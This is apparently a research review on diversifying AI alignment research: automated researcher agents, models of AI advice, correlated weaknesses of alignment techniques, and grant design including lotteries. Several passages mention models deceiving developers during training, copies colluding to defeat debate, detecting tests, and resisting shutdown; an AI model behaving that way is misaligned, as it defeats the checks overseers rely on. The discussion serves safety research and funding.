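The agents with the tightest restrictions proposed the most methods but finished last. Being able to test methods easily couldn't make up for a poor choice of training objective. The comparison used only one run of each kind on one small model, but the result is what a landscape model would predict if the restriction kept agents away from the higher peaks.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents more original by letting them test only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising. In the audits, the resulting method was much safer than the usual one for power seeking but less safe for sycophancy. So better approaches did exist further away in one case, but originality alone was a poor guide to finding them.

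Starting from human ideas didn't help in one test on jailbreaks. Some teams of five agents started with five different human ideas, some with one shared idea and some with none. The teams with five ideas explored more kinds of method at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 trials, and all the teams converged on a narrow range of methods. On a rugged landscape, different starting points should often lead to different peaks, so this part of the landscape may be fairly smooth. Alternatively, the agents may have abandoned the human ideas for methods they already tended to use.

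An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Nine agents given different starting directions improved faster and finished with better results than nine given none, which soon converged on a few kinds of method. The directions were deliberately vague, and giving agents specific AI-generated ideas worked much worse. The human ideas in the later study were detailed proposals, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. The later study also repeated its jailbreak test seven times for each type of team.

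Wen's agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers had closed 23 per cent after seven days of adjusting existing methods. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, and note that the agents' ideas often depend on features of the models and data used to develop them.

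### When everyone asks the same AI

People will also use AI for advice while continuing to do research themselves. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin studied this with an NK model in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. Each simulated community had 100 researchers. Each researcher's approach consisted of 20 choices, and the AI could advise on ten of them. In each round, a researcher copied their most successful contact, tried one change alone or asked the AI. They adopted the AI's suggestion only if it improved their whole approach, but a rejected suggestion still used up the round.

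The simplest AI advised everyone to copy the ten AI-related choices of the best researcher in the community. Moderate use of the AI improved the final results when those choices depended little on the other ten, with at least 80 per cent of dependencies staying within the same group of ten. At 70 per cent or less, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use did harm. Across all settings, the AI reduced the variety of approaches by 25 per cent on average.

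Less variety wasn't always bad, because sometimes the community was converging on a good solution. Uniform advice was most useful to researchers who could change only five of the 20 choices themselves. Those who could change 15 also made quick gains at first, but often ended up with worse solutions than they would have without AI.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies, randomisation and personalisation. With randomisation, the AI recommended the choices of a random researcher from the top tenth. This preserved the benefits of heavy use when the two halves were fully separate, but didn't help when they were closely connected, because the AI still didn't take each researcher's other choices into account. With personalisation, the AI found the one change that would most improve that researcher's own approach. This helped whether or not the halves were connected, and at low rates of use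 it kept or slightly increased variety. It helped even more when researchers concentrated their own efforts on choices the AI couldn't advise on.

Suppose an AI in the three-choice example can advise on the training signal and the checking method but not on assurance. If the best researcher is at 011, an AI giving uniform advice would recommend human ratings and internal checks to everyone. Someone at 001 would rise from 0.30 to 0.80, but someone at 110 would fall from 0.65 to 0.45, so they would reject the advice and lose a round. Personalised advice can still leave people on a lower peak, even when each step is the best one available. It would take a researcher at 000 to written principles and then to internal checks, leaving them on the lower peak at 110.

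*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, the 2025 conference paper by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues that preceded this study, was less favourable to personalisation. In it, the AI advised on only four of 20 choices but could change all four at once. When researchers consulted the AI instead of copying colleagues, personalised advice worked best at a low rate of use. At a high rate, the community settled too early, and a community where only half the members had the AI did better.

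Both studies assume that researchers can tell at once whether a suggestion helps, and the personalised AI knows the true effect of every change it considers. Fazelpour and colleagues found the same general pattern when the AI sometimes made mistakes, but their researchers could still recognise and reject bad advice. In alignment, a bad suggestion might raise a test score, and researchers could build on it for months.

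### How far will scientists venture?

AI could also change which problems researchers choose. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models questions as points on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Scientists earn more when their discoveries help others make decisions, but questions far from what is already known are harder to answer. The AI fills in the answers between two known points if they are close enough. For example, if researchers know the effects of 10 mg and 50 mg of a drug, it can work out the effect of 30 mg but not of 100 mg.

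In this model, a more capable AI can make scientists less adventurous before it makes them more so. Suppose that without AI, scientists would choose questions six units from existing knowledge. If the AI can fill gaps of only two units, they ignore it and still go six. If it can fill gaps of five, they may go only five, so that the AI can use their discovery. If it can fill gaps of eight, they go eight. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is Gans's main result. Gans considers the shorter distance in the middle case efficient, because the AI makes the new knowledge more useful.

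Unlike in the NK model, the AI here helps the people who use discoveries rather than making research itself easier, and there are no local peaks. For alignment, this suggests that researchers may choose projects that agents can easily develop further, which could temporarily make their work less adventurous. The assumption that AI only fills gaps is already out of date, though. Resolution points out that AI recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem. The assumption that AI's answers within the gaps are perfect also fits alignment poorly.

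### Are ideas from AI too similar?

Studies from 2026 disagree partly because they measure different kinds of variety. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. OpenAI's Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods. Anthropic's Claude Code ran 53 statistical models per attempt on average, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams.

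Automated researchers can run more analyses without exploring a wider range of research questions. Codex used the same basic type of statistical model in 95 per cent of its runs. The agents' conclusions were also easy to influence. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 90 per cent of runs, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed. An automated alignment researcher might similarly try many good experiments and still draw whatever conclusion it was told to look for.

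Open-ended ideas seem less varied. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of automated research systems, cites evidence that AI-generated ideas cluster in narrow areas, and that this may be a property of current models. One simulated scientific community got higher novelty scores than a single agent, but adding agents doesn't always help. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that discussion between agents can make them converge too early. It proposes generating ideas for individual researchers and then reducing the overlap across the whole group.

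Some evidence suggests that the problem is shrinking. For product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that newer models produced more varied ideas, and that combining models from different companies helped. Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 brought AI's coverage close to that of people, though AI still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored. Product ideas are very different from alignment agendas, but the findings suggest that a team could use cheap trials to find more varied ideas as well as to refine existing ones.

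### Does theory make automation more useful?

Resolution predicts that theory will catch mistakes in automated research that experiments miss. It says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

Suppose agents produce 10,000 ideas, of which 100 work. An experiment passes all the good ideas and 5 per cent of the bad ones, leaving 595 ideas, of which 17 per cent work. Repeating the same flawed experiment would pass the same bad ideas again. Suppose the agents instead try to prove that each remaining idea works, and the errors in this check are independent of the experiment's. If the check also passes all the good ideas and 5 per cent of the bad ones, about 125 ideas remain, of which 80 per cent work.

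In this calculation, a different experiment with independent errors would do as well as theory. Theory is better only if it shares fewer mistakes with the first experiment or rejects more bad ideas. Theory may also reject good ideas. If agents could find proofs for only 20 of the 100 good ideas, the final list would have about 45 ideas, and 45 per cent of them would work.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious objection, which is that automated research could make a dangerous AI look safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Checking a proof is a clear task, but people often misjudge what the result implies about a real AI system. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers could leave the mistakes that reviewers are worst at noticing. Agents with the same training may also make related mistakes, so ten papers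 that all rely on one false assumption could look like ten separate reasons for confidence.

A proof can contain the same false assumption as the experiment it is supposed to check. In the example above, suppose half of the bad ideas that pass the experiment depend on an assumption that is also in the proof. Those ideas would all pass the proof too, and the share of good ideas on the final list would fall from 80 to 28 per cent.

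Resolution accepts much of this. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. Resolution also says that its proofs will describe simplified systems, that more experiments could always add to the confidence the proofs give, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Its argument is therefore stronger for catching errors in reasoning than for catching a wrong description of the problem.

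Bowkis and colleagues add that dividing resources between research directions is a judgement that people find hard to check. They suggest testing agents on research completed after the agents' training data ends, so that the testers already know how it turned out.

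## What do the models imply for funders?

It is hard to judge how to divide money between research directions, partly because the right division depends on what the portfolio has to achieve. Suppose a funder supports four agendas, each with a 20 per cent chance of making advanced AI safe, and one success would be enough. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 20 per cent, the same as if the funder had supported only one.

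If each agenda supplies a part that the others can't work without, all four have to succeed. When each has a 20 per cent chance of success, the probability that all four succeed is 0.16 per cent if their outcomes are independent, but 20 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. Variety between the parts therefore doesn't help. The funder would do better to find the part most likely to fail and pay several teams to try different ways of building it.

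Developers may also use methods as layers, so that each catches some of the failures that get past the others. If three layers each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half of each layer's failures come from one condition that defeats all three, such as a model that can detect testing, they fail together about 5 per cent of the time. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Replacing one of the three with a layer that fails 20 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the rate of joint failure to about 1 per cent.

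### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue on similar grounds that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one whose weaknesses are common. They rated seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions that could stop a technique from working:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
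- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models start to deceive their developers early in training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behavior learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The next table uses their ratings to show which failure modes would affect every technique in a combination. Representation engineering means finding and adjusting the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

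| Techniques combined | Failure modes that affect all of them |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings, training on AI feedback, weak-to-strong training | Capability jumps, early deception, misbehavior from narrow training, judging as hard as doing, dangerous generalisation |
| Debate and representation engineering | Dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI and representation engineering | None |

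The techniques in the top row build on the standard way of training language models, so they share many weaknesses. They are also cheap to use. Scientist AI has different weaknesses largely because it departs from that process, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies that fear falling behind may therefore not use it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects are better placed to pursue such approaches, though a public funder would still need a plan to get somebody to adopt the result.

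The ratings are judgements, and some are shaky. For example, Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. In this method, a person splits a task among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the combined result. The combinations also look safer than they are if two failure modes tend to occur together. Early deception could defeat representation engineering, and collusion could defeat debate, so a model that deceives its developers and colludes with its copies might defeat both methods.

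Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and control, so their ratings can't show how much of today's whole portfolio would fail together. But the general pattern, that techniques built on the same training process share weaknesses, is plausible even if several ratings are wrong.

### Choosing which starts to expand

A funder can pay for early work on several agendas, see how each does, and expand the one that looks best, instead of choosing one before any work begins. How well this works depends on how many agendas the funder starts and how accurately it can assess the early work.

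Suppose the true values of the starts follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average start. The best of 10 starts then has an average value of 1.54, and the best of 20 has an average value of 1.87. But the funder sees only its own assessments. If these have the same spread, the expected true value of the start it chooses is

correlation between assessment and true value × expected highest assessment

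With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen start has an average value of 0.77 when there are 10 starts and 0.93 when there are 20, a gain of 0.16. Keeping 10 starts but raising the correlation to 0.7 increases the average to 1.08, which is about twice the gain. With its original assessments, the funder would need about 40 starts to reach the same average.

Funders can raise the correlation by assessing each start more than once and averaging the results. A correlation of 0.5 means the errors have three times the variance of the true values. Averaging k assessments with independent errors then gives a correlation of 1/√(1 + 3/k).

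| Starts | Assessments of each | Correlation with true value | Expected true value of the chosen start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 10 | About 3 | 0.70 | 1.08 |

A funder gets slightly more value from assessing ten starts twice each than from assessing twenty starts once each, and also saves the cost of ten starts. This works only if the two assessments of each start have different errors.

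Adding starts sometimes helps more than improving assessment. A funder with only two starts and a correlation of 0.5 can expect 0.28. Doubling to four starts would raise this to 0.51, while improving the correlation to 0.7 would raise it only to 0.39. More starts also help more when assessment is already good. At a correlation of 0.9, going from 10 starts to 20 adds 0.30, while perfect assessment would add only 0.15.

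The size of each start also matters, because a very small grant may not produce enough work to judge. Suppose the budget for starts is fixed, and halving a grant doubles the variance of the error in assessing it. Ten starts then give 0.77, as before, but spreading the same money over twenty gives 0.71, and concentrating it on five gives 0.74.

The funder could also expand two starts instead of one and keep whichever turns out better. With 10 starts and a correlation of 0.5, this raises the expected value from 0.77 to about 1.14, assuming full funding reveals the true values. This is the largest gain from any single change considered here, but it probably costs the most, since the funder must pay for a second full-sized project that it may abandon.

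### Long grants that tolerate failure

The two-stage example assumes that the terms of a grant don't affect the quality of a start. But scientists might choose different projects if they expected a funder to forgive failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied this by comparing two ways of funding biologists in the United States.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supports people rather than projects. It appointed scientists for five years, was fairly lenient at the first review, and reduced funding over two years if it decided not to renew an appointment. The typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, paid for a particular project over about three years. If the NIH didn't renew it, the money ran out.

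Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and depended mostly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators before their appointments, then compared how the two groups' output changed. They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent.

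HHMI investigators also failed more often. After adjusting for the papers' ages, they published 35 per cent more papers that had fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. A landscape model would predict both more big successes and more failures if scientists were making longer jumps, and the investigators' topics did shift towards subjects that were new to them.

Selection is the main problem with this comparison. HHMI's panels chose people they expected to do outstanding work, and may have noticed promise that doesn't show up in publication records, while weighting can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure. HHMI investigators also received more money and prestige, either of which could have brought them more citations, so the study can't separate the effect of patience from the appointment's other benefits. Because the scientists in both groups had already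 done excellent work, the result is a reason to give proven alignment researchers more freedom, but weaker evidence about newcomers with unusual ideas.

### Lotteries on a simulated landscape

A funder who wants more variety could also choose some projects at random. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin tested this by adding a funding body to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model. Avin's landscapes had many hills and varied in size. Each simulated scientist completed a project lasting two to seven years, added its value to the field's total, and then applied for money to work on the best adjacent project. New applicants appeared at random places and competed for the same money.

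Avin compared several funding rules:

- With perfect knowledge, the funder chose the most valuable projects.
- With peer review, it chose the most valuable projects it could assess, which had to be within two squares of earlier work.
- With a lottery, every applicant had the same chance.
- With a half-and-half rule, which Avin calls triage, it gave half the grants by peer review and half by lottery among the projects that reviewers couldn't assess.
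- With no new entrants, it kept funding the original scientists.

After 50 simulated years, the lottery had produced much more than peer review on large landscapes. In some simulations, a major discovery made similar projects less valuable and created a new hill elsewhere. The lottery then did about as well on large landscapes as funding based on perfect knowledge of projects' current values, probably because discoveries kept changing those values. On small landscapes, however, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, which used an earlier version of the model, found that past results were a slightly better guide than chance.

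The lottery's advantage depended on how far from earlier work reviewers could assess projects. The lottery beat peer review when their range was two or three squares. At a range of four or five squares, the half-and-half rule still beat pure peer review. Avin considers two squares realistic, citing a study in which reviewers' scores fell steeply once more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms were new to the field.

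Avin warns against using a single idealised model to set policy directly, and two of its assumptions matter a great deal for alignment. The first is that new applicants appear all over the landscape, so a lottery funds a variety of projects. But real applicants propose what they already know, or what they think a funder wants. If 90 of 100 applications propose improvements to standard training methods, a lottery will mostly fund those. The second is that the score adds up the value of every project. An alignment funder may care much more about finding one approach that works on very capable systems than about the total value of many small findings.

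The model also leaves out incompetent applicants and harmful projects. Real funders can face both, which is why they usually hold a lottery only among proposals that have passed a quality check.

### What partial lotteries have done in practice

*基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Nature* feature, reports that more than a dozen funders have used or tested partial lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to choose between proposals that its reviewers can't rank. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has put all qualifying proposals for its exploratory grants into a lottery since 2013. Some German programmes hold the lottery before the review, to decide who may submit a full application.

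The argument for using chance near the cut-off is that, in the two-stage example, if assessments of the borderline proposals are uncorrelated with their true value, choosing the highest-scoring ones is no better than drawing names. 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which 43 reviewers scored the same 25 NIH applications and hardly agreed. But reviewers can often tell very strong and very weak proposals apart, so a lottery covering every application would throw away useful information.

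Lotteries have changed who applies for grants and who receives them. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, introduced one for its small grants in 2022, partly to reduce the burden on assessors. According to 虎嗅网, applications rose by about 70 per cent, and the share from applicants of Asian background rose from 13 to 19 per cent. At a German foundation that held its lottery before review, women's share of the grants rose from 38 to about 47 per cent, and the estimated cost of reviewing fell by 68 per cent.

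Partial randomisation may have little effect on bias when reviewers still decide who enters the draw. NERC (2025), the UK's environmental research council, found slightly less bias in a partially randomised scheme than in its earlier schemes, but the difference depended heavily on which names were drawn. NERC also notes that a lottery can't correct bias in earlier decisions.

None of this shows that lotteries produce better research. The most relevant evidence comes from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which offers up to €175,000 for two years of unusual, risky research. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and the fund draws lots among some of the proposals that pass. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) found that citations varied more among 1000 Ideas projects than among the fund's standard projects.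 They also found that, after the award, grant holders combined fields in new ways more often than unsuccessful applicants did.

About a fifth of the grant holders who answered a survey said their original approach had failed. In Vingre's own summary, *Funding high-risk research*, the figure is about a quarter. The programme has cost €16.32 million so far, and its projects have led to €47.5 million in further grants. This is encouraging because it shows that other funders liked the results, but it doesn't show that the results were important. Vingre and colleagues also found that novelty counted for more, and past citations for less, in decisions that involved the lottery. They call this finding indicative because few proposals reached the draw.

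Most of these effects could come from the programme's small grants, anonymous review or tolerance of failure rather than from chance. A funder who wants to copy the programme for alignment should probably start with those features.

A clear advantage of a lottery is that it allows a fair comparison between winners and losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the New Zealand lottery in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the plausible range ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the money could have reduced output by a third or increased it by more than a third. An alignment funder would need several hundred similar grants, or a measure with much less random variation, to learn whether its own money makes a difference.

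虎嗅网 also reports an objection from philosophers of science, who argue that a project's value depends on the methods it draws on and the existing problems it answers, which experts can consider but random selection ignores. Because this objection is about interdependence, it is strongest where an agenda is useful only in combination with another one, and weakest where each project could succeed alone.

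### Designing grants for alignment research

Seed grants make most sense where a little work reveals a lot about an agenda, as when a team can try a training method on small models in a month. A programme of proofs may reveal almost nothing in its first year, so a funder would do better to support fewer such groups for longer. Some experimental projects in the Austrian programme had the same difficulty, spending the whole two years solving problems with their methods and ending with unanalysed data.

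If a funder makes seed grants, it should reserve enough money to expand the successful ones, because in the two-stage example all of the benefit comes from the expansion. A funder that spends its entire budget on 20 starts depends on other funders to expand the best ones, and they may prefer more established work. When its assessments are unreliable, a funder should also be willing to expand two starts, partly to find out which assessment was right.

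Protected time is most valuable when early results predict later ones badly, as in Levinthal and Posen's simulations. A funder could copy HHMI by guaranteeing money for several years and making the first review lenient. But the funder then can't move the money if something better comes along, so long guarantees suit people with a strong record more than untested groups.

Researchers also need to be able to fail at a project without ending their careers. For this reason, the Austrian programme doesn't pay doctoral students and requires grant holders to have at least a half-time post funded from another source. Many alignment researchers work at small non-profits and have no such post. Promising them six or twelve months' salary after a project ends might encourage risky work more than a larger research budget would.

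Replication is a cheap way to improve assessment before a large commitment. In the two-stage example with a correlation of 0.5, half of the winner's apparent advantage is luck. Before multiplying a team's budget by ten, a funder could spend a few per cent of the new grant to have another team try to reproduce the main result with its own tests. AI agents can do some of this work, preferably using a different model from the one that produced the result.

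Funders have a different reason to pay for negative results. Suppose 20 approaches look equally promising, and researchers choose among them without knowing which ones have already failed. Twenty projects will then cover only about 13 of the approaches. The other seven or so projects will repeat earlier work, and nobody can use them as replications because the first attempts are unpublished. A funder could hold back the last tenth of each grant until the team has published what it tried, including what didn't work. This is less useful where failures depend on details that are hard to write down.

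Exit rules work best if the funder and the team agree on them at the start, when neither has a result to defend. The rules should specify what evidence would count, such as the share of sound trials that succeed, and who will judge it, preferably someone other than the person who chose the grant. Phasing out funding, as HHMI does, also makes it easier for a team to admit that an agenda has stalled.

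Some expertise is worth keeping after an agenda ends. Dung and Mai recommend holding alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. Their example is a way of training AI systems that don't resist shutdown, which developers might need if resistance became a serious problem. Keeping one member of a ten-person team for five years costs about as much as running the whole team for six months. That is worth paying for if rebuilding the team would take two years and the method might be needed urgently. If the knowledge is mostly in code and papers that AI agents can use, paying to maintain them may be enough.

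### Large funders and small funders

If a dominant funder underrates an agenda, the whole field may neglect it, because researchers may have no other source of funding. The agenda then produces no evidence that could change the funder's mind. A large funder therefore has to create some of the variety that several independent funders would provide, for example by giving part of its budget to outsiders who can make grants without its approval.

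If three assessors judge independently, control their own budgets, and each have a 30 per cent chance of recognising a good but unusual proposal, the chance that at least one funds it is 66 per cent. They are also more likely than a single assessor to fund bad proposals. If each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a bad proposal for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 27 per cent.

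Letting one assessor approve a proposal alone may be acceptable if the proposal would only waste money. If it could do serious harm, the funder should require agreement between assessors. When two of the three must approve, the bad proposal's chance of being funded falls to about 3 per cent and the good one's to 22 per cent. The same funder could reasonably let individuals approve small theoretical projects alone but require several people to approve work that might make AI systems more dangerous.

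A small funder, by contrast, is adding to a portfolio that already exists, so it should consider how much its grant improves the overall chance of success. In the earlier example of six agendas that all need an assumption with a 20 per cent chance of being true, the probability that at least one works is just under 20 per cent. A seventh such agenda adds less than 0.2 percentage points. An independent agenda with a 5 per cent chance of success adds 4 points, about 25 times as much, even though it is half as likely to work as any of the others.

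Small funders should also consider what would happen without them. If a large funder would have supported the same project, a small grant frees the large funder's money for the next project on its list. The small funder has in effect paid for a project it didn't choose. It can often avoid this by asking the large funder what it has turned down and why.

Whether a small funder should back a project that a large funder rejected depends partly on why it was rejected. A large funder may turn down a project because it is too small to be worth the staff time, because it falls between two programmes, or because nobody on the staff understands the subject. In these cases, a small funder with the right knowledge has an advantage. But if several well-informed people have looked at an agenda and found the same flaw, it is probably unfunded for a good reason. Small funders also need to talk to each other,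 since ten of them looking for neglected work could all find the same agenda.

### The case for concentrating the money

The calculations so far may overstate the value of variety, because they assume that a funder can always find another start as good as the last. Few people in alignment research can lead a new direction. Suppose the ten best available leaders already have funding, and the next ten would produce starts that are half a standard deviation worse on average. Doubling from 10 starts to 20 then raises the expected value of the chosen one from 0.77 to only about 0.79, instead of 0.93. Doubling could even do harm if the new groups hire experienced researchers away from the first ten.

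Fixed costs also favour fewer projects. If an agenda needs $4 million for a core team, software and computing power before it can run a useful experiment, a funder with $20 million would spend 20 per cent of its budget on these costs for one agenda, 40 per cent for two and 80 per cent for four. Five agendas would leave nothing for research. These costs are highest for work on large models and lowest for theory, so a funder might reasonably support one or two expensive experimental groups and a larger number of mathematicians.

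A short deadline can rule out a staged approach. A two-year seed stage followed by three years of expansion is too slow for a funder who expects dangerous systems in three years. That funder should probably choose the most promising agendas now and accept a higher risk of being wrong. Funders who disagree about deadlines could divide the work, with some supporting methods that companies can use soon and others supporting methods that need a decade.

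In the two-stage example, an unsuccessful start costs only its grant, but a weak alignment project can also take up the time of experienced supervisors and reviewers. A harmful one might make AI systems more capable without making them safer, or give a developer unjustified confidence in a dangerous model. If the average additional project does harm, the funder should leave the money unspent or save it for later, however much variety the project would add.

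These are strong arguments against funding many small groups just to increase their number, but weaker arguments for putting most of the money into one family of methods, because a large organisation can still pursue different ideas. Resolution, which has a large grant and independent research directors, is a test of this. If the directors choose work that rests on different assumptions, the field gets shared staff and computing power without relying on one idea. If they gradually settle on the same assumptions, the grant will have bought much less variety than its size suggests, and smaller funders will have more reason to fund work elsewhere.
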